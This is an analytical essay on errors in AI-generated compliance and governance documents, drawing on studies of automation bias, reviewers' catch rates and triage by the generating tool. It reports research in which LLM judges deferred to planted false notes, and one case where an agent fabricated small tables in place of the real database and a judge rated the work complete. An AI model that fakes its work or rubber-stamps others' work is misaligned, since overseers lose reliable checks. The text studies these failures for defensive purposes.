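Anonymous critics of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, alleged that 493 of 494 leaked security audit reports were nearly identical and that their conclusions had been written in advance. Delve rejected the accusations and said that independent auditors issue the final reports.

If the critics are right, this is fabrication rather than a failure of review. Checking the evidence can't correct a conclusion that never depended on it. A customer who received only one report also couldn't see the alleged pattern, which appears only when someone compares many reports.

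### How the errors came to light

Outsiders exposed the errors in all four of the main cases.

| Document | Who found the errors | How | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Journalists | Found that cited sources did not exist | 15 days |
| Deloitte's Australian report | A university researcher | Recognised a false book title | 7 weeks |
| KPMG's report | A company that sells citation checks | Ran an automated search, then read the sources | About 7 months |
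| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | Opposing lawyers | Found errors in the citations | About 1 week |

None of them needed confidential records, because the footnotes were public, and so were most of the sources or the catalogues that should have listed them. Rudge did not have to open a source at first, because he knew the author's work. The journalist who took up his complaint then confirmed with Crawford that the books did not exist.

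The people who found the errors also had reasons to look for them that the documents' own reviewers lacked. Boies Schiller Flexner's job was to find weaknesses in the motion, and it did so in about a week. KPMG's report circulated for months among readers who had little to gain from checking it. These incentives plausibly explain the difference, but four cases are too few to show that they do.

*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) uses several court cases to show that even motivated outsiders can miss errors. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a US appeals court found that a brief cited nonexistent cases and remarked that the opposing lawyers had failed to catch them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers apparently learned of the invented quotations only when the court raised the matter. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a plaintiff sent false citations to two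 sets of defendants. One set reported them, and the other replied without mentioning them. These lawyers had clients' interests to protect and legal databases to search, so they had more reason and more means to check for errors than most readers of a risk assessment do.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

The public learns about a faulty document only if somebody finds the fault and publicises it. Ten known cases in a year could mean 20 faulty documents if outsiders expose half of them, or 1,000 if they expose one in a hundred. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of documents that organisations released, which nobody has counted either.

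Some errors have certainly gone unreported. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero scanned papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found false citations in papers that had already passed peer review. GPTZero also chooses what to investigate, and its reports on the largest consultancies attract attention because the firms are famous, so the known cases can't show whether those firms make more errors than smaller ones.

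The known cases are also a poor guide to which errors are common. Anyone can easily show that a book was invented by searching a catalogue or asking the supposed author. Suppose AI tools invent a source in 100 documents and misread a contract in another 100, and outsiders expose 20 of the invented sources and one of the misread contracts. Someone reading the news would think invented sources were 20 times as common, although the two errors are equally frequent.

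It can take a lawsuit to expose wrong classifications. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a case in which an LLM sorted existing grants by whether they met the criteria for termination. It classified a study of whaling as related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and it marked an overwhelming number of grants for termination. The court found serious errors. Checking for missing sources would not have revealed them, because the LLM had mislabelled real grants.

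Most governance outputs are even harder for outsiders to check because they are based on private records. A customer who receives the invented company's risk assessment has no access to the amendment that changed the retention period, and a researcher like Rudge would see nothing odd about 90 days. The error could stay in the assessment for years without anyone having a reason to report it.

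## Why do reviewers accept wrong outputs?

Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell told their staff to verify AI output, but reviewers at both firms let false citations through. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting a known number of them in experiments. These experiments also suggest several causes, and more than one can affect the same reviewer.

### Professionals who received wrong AI advice

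*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

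The physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it got only about 62% of the altered cases right.

No group in this trial worked without AI, so the gap may combine two effects: wrong advice misled some physicians, and others only lacked the help that correct advice gave the first group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to below the level people reached on their own.

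*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that looks more like document review. The AI system in the study scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives its reasons. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to check from the video alone. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

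The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse.

The experts also seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a faulty output without changing their ratings, but an expert whose own score was right should have kept it when the AI's was wrong. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors moved towards the false score, so the errors rarely made a rating worse. Compliance reviewers have to correct the AI's verdict, which the experts in this experiment were not asked to do.

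The 44% could be too high or too low as a guide to governance work. The experts had formed their own view of each video before they saw the AI's, whereas the reviewer in the invented company starts from the tool's draft and so may miss more errors. On the other hand, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, unlike whether a vendor deletes data after 90 days. The experts' initial scores agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the "missed" errors may have been differences of opinion.

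### Watching a tool that is usually right

People check a tool less once it has worked well. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes one regular AI user: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The researchers then tested 36 programmers, who each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that passed the checks. The programmers had read that the checks covered only basic functionality, much as a compliance officer might know that a green tick only means a system is connected. They still fixed just 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result.

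The programmers caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. So a failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. But the second figure comes from just six people, and there was no overall difference in how often programmers caught hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

Long before LLMs, psychologists had found that people monitor less carefully when they have an automated aid. Skitka and her colleagues had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events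 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

The researchers had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges were always right. On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so their problem was not an inflated opinion of it. They would have learned nothing new from a notice that "AI can make mistakes", such as the one on Vanta's help page.

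Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In Skitka's simulator, the joystick needed constant attention, and the aid appeared to be monitoring the gauges. Similarly, a compliance reviewer has other documents to finish, and the tool appears to have checked this one already. The review also concluded that experts are susceptible as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't solve the problem.

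### Following advice against the evidence

Poor monitoring explains why people fail to look for errors, but people also follow wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

The aid in Skitka's study gave six wrong instructions, and the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Some students may never have looked at the gauges, so these figures don't distinguish the weak form of automation bias from the strong form.

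*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
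|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Some of the fall may reflect difficult images that the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Difficult images do not easily explain the drop of 60 percentage points among the least experienced, who did almost as well as the others when the suggestion was right.

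A radiologist can at least see the whole image, whereas the reviewer in the invented company sees only the passages that the tool cites.

### Rare errors

People are also worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to say that nothing is there.

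Missing rare errors is a different problem from trust in automation, because no tool advised Wolfe's participants. A reviewer who distrusts AI could still miss the one wrong claim in a hundred because the previous 99 were correct.

It also suggests that experiments with AI may overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later AI suggestions wrong, Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial saw errors in half of their cases. Researchers need this many errors to get usable data from a short session, but a company would probably abandon a tool that was wrong so often. If errors are much rarer in practice, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. How much smaller is uncertain, because checking a claim against a contract is slower and more deliberate than searching a picture.

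### Fluent prose

People who don't understand a subject often write about it in vague or clumsy sentences, which warns the reader. LLMs write smoothly whether or not the content is right, so readers lose that warning. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated LLM answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which an LLM can produce without having read any sources.

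An experiment on company reports shows what people notice instead of whether a figure is correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from real reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", although the researchers had chosen it. The task is close to governance work because participants compared a claim with its source data and there was a known right answer.

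Reviewers caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for a valid figure, such as the rules that it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. These rules were at the bottom of every screen. An LLM seldom swaps digits, but it can easily copy a real number that isn't the one requested.

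Neither experiment proves that fluency causes people to accept errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. NEJM Clinician describes the Pakistani physicians as facing a "fluency trap", but the trial compared correct advice with incorrect advice and did not test the effect of fluency. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong claims in polished and unpolished prose and compare how often they caught the errors.

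There is better evidence that people don't realise when they have accepted a wrong output. Dissanayake and colleagues asked the programmers how confident they were that each solution met all the requirements. When they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect. A company that asks reviewers to record their confidence would therefore learn little about which approvals are wrong.

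The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects the programmers caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. They helped to identify when a particular programmer had worked more carefully, but not which programmers were more careful than others.

### Time and effort

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have been enough to catch the ones they missed. But the successful programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. In interviews before the experiment, another AI user said she was "more mindless" when rushing because she just needed to finish, even if the quality was lower.

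Extra time doesn't help every reviewer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Slower participants were more accurate, however, once the analysis accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Even so, someone who doesn't understand which emissions count may gain little from looking at the table for longer.

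Many reviewers don't have even 55 seconds per claim. At 55 seconds each, the 100 claims in the invented company's queue would take about an hour and a half. Beck's participants also had the relevant table already on the screen, so they didn't have to find a contract or an amendment that nobody had mentioned.

Rejecting a claim also tends to take more work than approving it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of the participants to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this result as evidence of automation bias, but they don't mention that the requirement did not reduce overall accuracy. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, because participants who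 had to supply a correction also rejected fewer correct figures.

In an ordinary review the difference in effort can be much larger. The reviewer can approve the 90-day claim with one click. To reject it, she may have to find the amendment, write a comment and persuade the colleague who prepared the draft, all before a deadline. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the compliance firm Wolters Kluwer, expects people at banks to defer to the AI if their employer rewards speed (American Banker, *Another potential AI problem*).

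Rewarding accuracy may not be enough to fix this. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%, and found no meaningful effect. The bonus was small, so a larger one might have worked, but it couldn't help people apply a rule they don't understand.

### When people catch errors or reject good advice

People also sometimes make too little use of what an AI tool produces. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial with 50 US physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the main figures. Physicians with access to an LLM had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians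 without access to it.

The physicians had a tool that outperformed them but gained almost nothing from it. Some may have rejected good answers, while others may have asked the LLM poor questions and so never received good answers. Either way, a company that responded to automation bias by telling everyone to distrust AI could make this problem worse.

Expertise gives reviewers some protection against accepting wrong outputs. Among Dissanayake's programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Programming skill seemed to help, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a compliance team should choose reviewers who know contracts or hiring law rather than those who know the tool best. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation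 of breast-imaging decisions, more senior trainees were also much less susceptible to automation bias.

The people most at risk from an AI tool's wrong advice may also benefit most from using it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. An organisation that takes the tool away to protect junior staff would therefore also deprive them of its correct suggestions.

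Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. About 1,200 of Beck's participants had completed a survey on AI a week before the task, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures, but four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it hurt. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the same suspicion could lower a reviewer's accuracy.

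Beck and colleagues also found no sign that first impressions matter. Some participants saw three correct figures at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but both groups treated the later figures alike. Bengio and colleagues, however, write that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, and Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions for that reason. Three figures may be too few to shape behaviour, or the effect may depend on the task. Bengio and colleagues say the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

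Accountability may do less to prevent these errors than managers hope. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias decision making performance high tech cockpits*, tested pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A signature line on a risk assessment resembles the accountability that the researchers imposed, so it may not help either.

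Some of the pilots also "remembered" seeing warnings that had never appeared. When people explain how they made a decision, they may describe what they would normally do and believe they did it. The reviewer in the invented company may sincerely say she checked the contract for every claim when she did not.

Catch rates can also improve. In Dissanayake's study, programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the gain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which warnings about doubtful recommendations raised the scores of physicians with AI training by 7.6 percentage points.

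### Is a more accurate tool harder to supervise?

Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, told American Banker that complacency is a greater risk with models that are usually right. In his view, reviewers who check a tool every day and never find a mistake will stop paying attention. The experiments above support him on the catch rate. But a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily leave more errors in the document, because there are fewer errors to catch:

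errors left = number of claims × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the reviewer in the invented company reads all 400 claims and becomes less vigilant as the tool improves. The catch rates below are invented.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong claims | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 75% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 2% | 8 | 30% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 4 | 0% | 4 |

The second tool makes half as many errors as the first but leaves more of them in the document, because the reviewer now catches less than half of them. A better tool can therefore lead to a worse result, but only if the improvement is modest and vigilance falls steeply. Once the tool's error rate is below 2.5%, the document will contain fewer errors than with the first tool even if the reviewer catches none.

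Wolfe's figures lead to a similar answer. When tools are rare, people miss a much larger share of them but far fewer in total. If 500 of 1,000 pictures contain a tool, people who miss 7% of the tools will miss 35. If only ten of the pictures contain one, people who miss 30% will miss three.

Skitka's experiment allows a more direct test because she compared people with and without automation. Students with the automated aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless argued that her results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

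| | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| All 100 events | 11.3 | 16.3 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six. If each error it caused did more than 1.8 times as much damage as each error it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

An LLM governance tool might eliminate dozens of wrong dates and misspelled names that a tired employee would have missed, while introducing a false statement about how the law applies. The document would contain fewer errors but could be more dangerous to rely on. The errors that remain in a good tool's output may also be the hardest to find, such as a claim that matches the original contract but not the amendment.

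Producing more documents can also cancel the benefit. Suppose the 2% tool is so convenient that the company produces ten risk assessments instead of one. If the reviewer still catches 30% of the errors, 56 errors will remain across the ten documents, compared with ten in the single document produced with the original tool. The company will have more wrong claims in circulation, even though each assessment has fewer on average.

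With a more accurate tool, the reviewer also removes fewer errors per hour. She reads the same 400 claims in either case, but removes 30 errors with the 10% tool and only 2.4 with the 2% tool. If the review takes 40 hours, that is about 80 minutes per error with the first tool and almost 17 hours with the second. A manager could reasonably ask whether the review is still worthwhile, but that depends on how serious those two or three errors are, which nobody knows until someone finds them.

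A more accurate tool also makes a larger share of the reviewer's objections false, even if she stays equally vigilant. Suppose she performs like the experts in *EduPanel*, catching 44% of wrong claims and objecting to 10% of correct ones. With a tool that gets 10% of claims wrong, she makes about 54 objections, of which 18 are right. With one that gets 2% wrong, she makes about 43, of which only three or four are right. The colleagues who have to answer her objections will learn that they are usually wrong and may stop checking them carefully.

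Over time, reviewers may lose some of the skill they need to check the tool. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. They caution that research on such effects is at an early stage. If the same happens to compliance staff, a reviewer who once knew what a normal retention clause looked like may come to depend on the tool to recognise one.

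## What happens when the same tool decides what people review?

When a tool sorts its own claims into "needs review" and "low risk", most claims never reach a reviewer. The labels also influence anyone who does read a claim, because both people and AI models tend to find what a label has led them to expect.

### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose the invented company adjusts its tool, which now flags 80 of the 400 claims in the risk assessment instead of 100. The tool now sorts better, because the 80 flagged claims include 24 of the 40 wrong ones, while the earlier 100 included only 20. The reviewer still recognises 75% of the wrong claims she sees, so she catches 18, and 22 stay in the document.

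She was given six of those 22 to review and missed the errors. The other 16 were among the 320 claims that never reached her, so more training, more time or a better reviewer could remove six errors at most.

In general:

errors left = E × (1 − r × d)

E is the number of errors, r is the triage recall (the share of errors that reach the reviewer) and d is the catch rate (the share of those that she recognises). Here the formula gives 40 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) = 22 missed errors. The table changes only the triage recall, keeping the catch rate at 75% and the queue at 80 claims.

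| Triage recall | Wrong claims in the queue | Caught | Seen but missed | Never seen | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60% | 24 | 18 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 30% | 12 | 9 | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| 20% (80 claims picked at random) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 32 | 34 |

Perfect triage with the current reviewer would leave 10 errors, while a perfect reviewer with the current triage would leave 16. So the company has more to gain from improving the triage, although training its own reviewer is far easier than changing a vendor's software.

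### When the tool is confident in its mistakes

A triage recall of 60% depends on the tool having some indication of where it went wrong, which it often won't have. For example, if the tool found the original contract but missed the amendment, nothing would lead it to mark the 90-day claim as doubtful. If many of the errors are like this, recall could fall to 30%, which would leave 31 errors in the document, 28 of them unseen.

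The company would probably not notice, because the reviewer still catches 75% of the wrong claims in her queue. She now finds nine errors instead of 18, and a manager could easily take the drop as a sign that the tool has become more accurate.

Real models make many confident mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three small open models to answer questions about company filings, for example by working out a growth rate from a table. Wang then had the models answer each question eight more times and counted the original answer as confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On the main set of questions, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

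Wang then compared ways of choosing which answers a person should review, assuming time for 20% of them, the same share as 80 claims out of 400. One method asks the model whether its own answer is true or false and sends the most doubtful answers to the reviewer. This queue contained 32% to 37% of all the wrong answers, which is close to the pessimistic row in the table. These figures make the method look slightly worse than it is, because the models got 30% to 40% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have fitted only half to two-thirds of the errors into the queue.

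That explanation doesn't apply to the confident errors, which made up at most 19% of answers. Self-assessment put 23% of the confident errors in the queue for one model, 22% for another and 7% for the third. A random 20% of the answers would have contained about 20% of the confident errors, so random selection would have worked better than self-assessment at finding them for the third model.

Signals from inside the model worked better. Wang trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was wrong. The probes put 26% to 40% of the confident errors in the queue. But a company that rents its model from a vendor can't use probes, because it doesn't have access to the model's internals. A probe trained on one set of financial questions also did noticeably worse on another, so a company would have to train one for each kind of task.

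### When triage works

Triage can work much better if the checker has a nearly correct answer for comparison. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three LLMs translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of three stronger LLMs then judged a sample of the translations, using an existing human translation as a reference. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, independently judged 500 of the same translations.

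The panel flagged 185 of the 190 translations that Metzger considered wrong, or 97.4%. It also flagged 102 of the 310 that Metzger considered valid. A tool that did equally well on the invented risk assessment would flag 39 of the 40 wrong claims, along with about 118 correct ones. The reviewer's queue would be almost twice as long as before, and three-quarters of the flags would be false. But if she still caught 75% of the errors in the queue, only 11 errors would remain in the document. The 500 translations included many difficult cases, so an ordinary document might produce fewer false flags.

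People mostly need triage when no reference translation exists, so Metzger also had the panel's models score translations without one. The worst-scoring 20% contained 94.7% of the serious errors. However, the same three models had used the reference to label which errors were serious, so the result may partly reflect those models' own tendencies. A serious error scored worse than another translation 97% of the time by the panel's labels and 92% by Metzger's, which is still very good. When the scoring models were only about as good as the translators, the worst 20% contained 79.2% of the errors the panel had labelled serious.

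The invented company's tool is more like Wang's models than Metzger's panel, because it judges its own work. It has the contract, as the panel had the human translation, but only the version that originally misled it.

### What a label does to the next reader

The formula treats the 320 unflagged claims as unread. Suppose the reviewer reads them too, each labelled "low risk". At her usual catch rate, she would find 12 of the 16 errors. If the label made her half as likely to recognise an error, she would find six.

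In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of this kind in AI models. They studied "agentic judges", LLMs that grade another AI's work and have tools to inspect it. For example, a judge might query a database to check whether an AI agent copied all the records. Many developers hope that a judge that can gather its own evidence will rely on it.

Four judges each graded about 980 pieces of work three times, and the researchers took each judge's majority verdict. The work came from five collections, which included database changes, file sorting, web research and software fixes. The judges then graded the same work three more times with one sentence added to their instructions. It said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and determined "with confidence" that it failed some of the requirements, or that it met all of them. This sentence always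 contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was false whenever that verdict was correct. Automated tests and other fixed checks supplied the right answers.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Range across the five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 36% to 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 6% to 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 12% to 77% |
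| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 3% to 27% |

The paper's headline result is that one false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches the average for Opus 4.7 when each collection counts equally. The 77% figure comes from only 47 verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes, at 76.3%, and the least accurate when a false note contradicted each of its correct verdicts, at 47.0%. Sonnet 4.6 was the steadiest, but it had produced the work in two of the collections, which may have made it more likely to defend that work.

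The judges often had the right answer but deferred to the expert. In one case, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and marked the work as failed. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classify the reversals. The panel attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals to this kind of deference. In other reversals, the judge invented a task requirement or stopped looking too soon.

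One example of stopping too soon is much like the effect of a "low risk" label. An agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees but instead made up its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge ran 30 checks, found the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. When told in a note that the work was definitely complete, the judge ran 11 checks, called the sample data a "minor concern" and rated the work 95% complete.

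The wording of the note had a large effect. In a further test with Sonnet 4.6, the judge had to identify which kinds of error a piece of work contained. When a note said that a domain expert had found every kind on the list, the judge marked 65% of those it had previously left blank. When the note said that the expert had flagged these errors and that they "should be verified", it marked 22%. With another wording, the effect was larger when the note came from a domain expert (80%) than from an automated checker (54%) or another LLM (38%). Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average across the judges and collections.

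These results probably overstate what an ordinary triage label would do. The notes contradicted the judge every time, so they were right only in the roughly one-quarter of cases where the judge was wrong. An organisation would soon stop using a triage tool that was right so rarely. The notes also corrected some mistakes. Sonnet 4.6 lost 78 correct verdicts but gained 81, so its accuracy hardly changed, while Opus 4.7 lost 287 and gained 150. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts, which prevented more than two-thirds of the harmful reversals but also more than half of the useful ones.

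### Are false reassurances worse than false alarms?

A "low risk" label on a wrong claim gives false reassurance. In Brown's experiment, false reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success in four of the five collections. For web research, false reports of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, while false reports of success overturned 14%. The software fixes were the only exception, with 21% overturned by false reports of failure and 36% by false reports of success.

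Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false reassurance was more dangerous than false warnings. They asked LLMs to audit short pieces of software for security flaws and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present at a particular line, and others falsely stated that one was missing. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, across 16,572 audits and 11 model configurations.

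The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false reassurances. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points. Some models' results barely changed, often because they reported a flaw in nearly everything they reviewed. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79% on software without the flaw. When a false alarm said that a check was missing, the model looked for the check and found it.

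The model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances. So the model could usually identify a false reassurance, but it seldom checked reassurances unless asked to.

The two studies may disagree because their notes differed. Brown's judges had to rule out every possible failure before they could reject a general statement that the work had failed, and some found a debatable detail instead. Liu and Gao's models could dismiss a warning about line 12 by reading that line. A label on a single claim in a risk assessment is more like Liu and Gao's notes, because it gives the reviewer a reason to move on to the next claim.

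Liu and Gao also tested ways to make the models more careful. Rewording the reassurances as claims that still needed verification raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but on new software the gain was only about 8 points and could have been chance. Checking each note in a separate step and showing the auditor which notes the software contradicted worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false reassurances from 54% to 66% in a test whose hypotheses the researchers had fixed in advance. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that could also have been chance.

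### Do labels affect people in the same way?

All the judges and auditors in those two studies were AI models. The closest evidence about people comes from medical images and faces.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart. The first time, there was no AI. On the other three occasions, each X-ray had a label, "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong.

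Four of the wrong labels marked a cancer as "normal". The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan for these patients 2.7% of the time without labels and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time with them, depending on how the researchers presented the AI. Because the same radiologists read the same images both ways, this is good evidence that the labels caused the misses. However, the figures come from only five radiologists and four images, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

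Bernstein and colleagues also describe an older mammography study by Alberdi that resembles triage even more closely. Some readers had software to help them find cancers, and others did not. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers with software reported it, compared with 46% of those without, even though the readers with software could see the whole image.

The lowest miss rate with labels, 20.7%, came when the program also drew a box around the suspicious area in every image it called abnormal. The four mislabelled cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged images and left more attention for the rest. If they are right, a document review tool might help reviewers by marking the doubtful phrase instead of the whole claim. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain the improvement.

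Experiments on faces suggest the same. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. An earlier verdict on whether the faces matched shifted their ratings, and it made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a person or a computer. Brown's judge, by contrast, gave human experts more weight than software. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a replication in which the bias grew when masks covered part of the faces. People may therefore rely more on an earlier verdict when the evidence is harder to read.

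Telling people to disregard the labels may not help much. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which a fictitious algorithm mislabelled 20% of the face pairs. Participants followed the labels despite instructions to ignore them.

None of these people were checking written claims against documents, a slower task that allows more time to reconsider. Still, a reviewer who reads the 320 "low risk" claims will probably miss more of the errors in them than she would without the label.

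### Sampling the claims the tool did not flag

To find out what the triage misses, somebody has to read some of the claims it set aside. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for disclosure routinely draw a random sample from the documents it rejected and count how many were relevant. They call this an elusion test. The UK audit regulator's hypothetical firm, whose auditors test only the contracts above a risk threshold, could also sample the contracts below it.

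In the invented company, 16 of the 320 unflagged claims (5%) are wrong. Suppose the reviewer draws 60 of the 320 at random and checks each one fully against the source data. On average, the sample will contain three wrong claims. If she finds three, her best estimate for the whole group is 3/60 × 320, which is 16.

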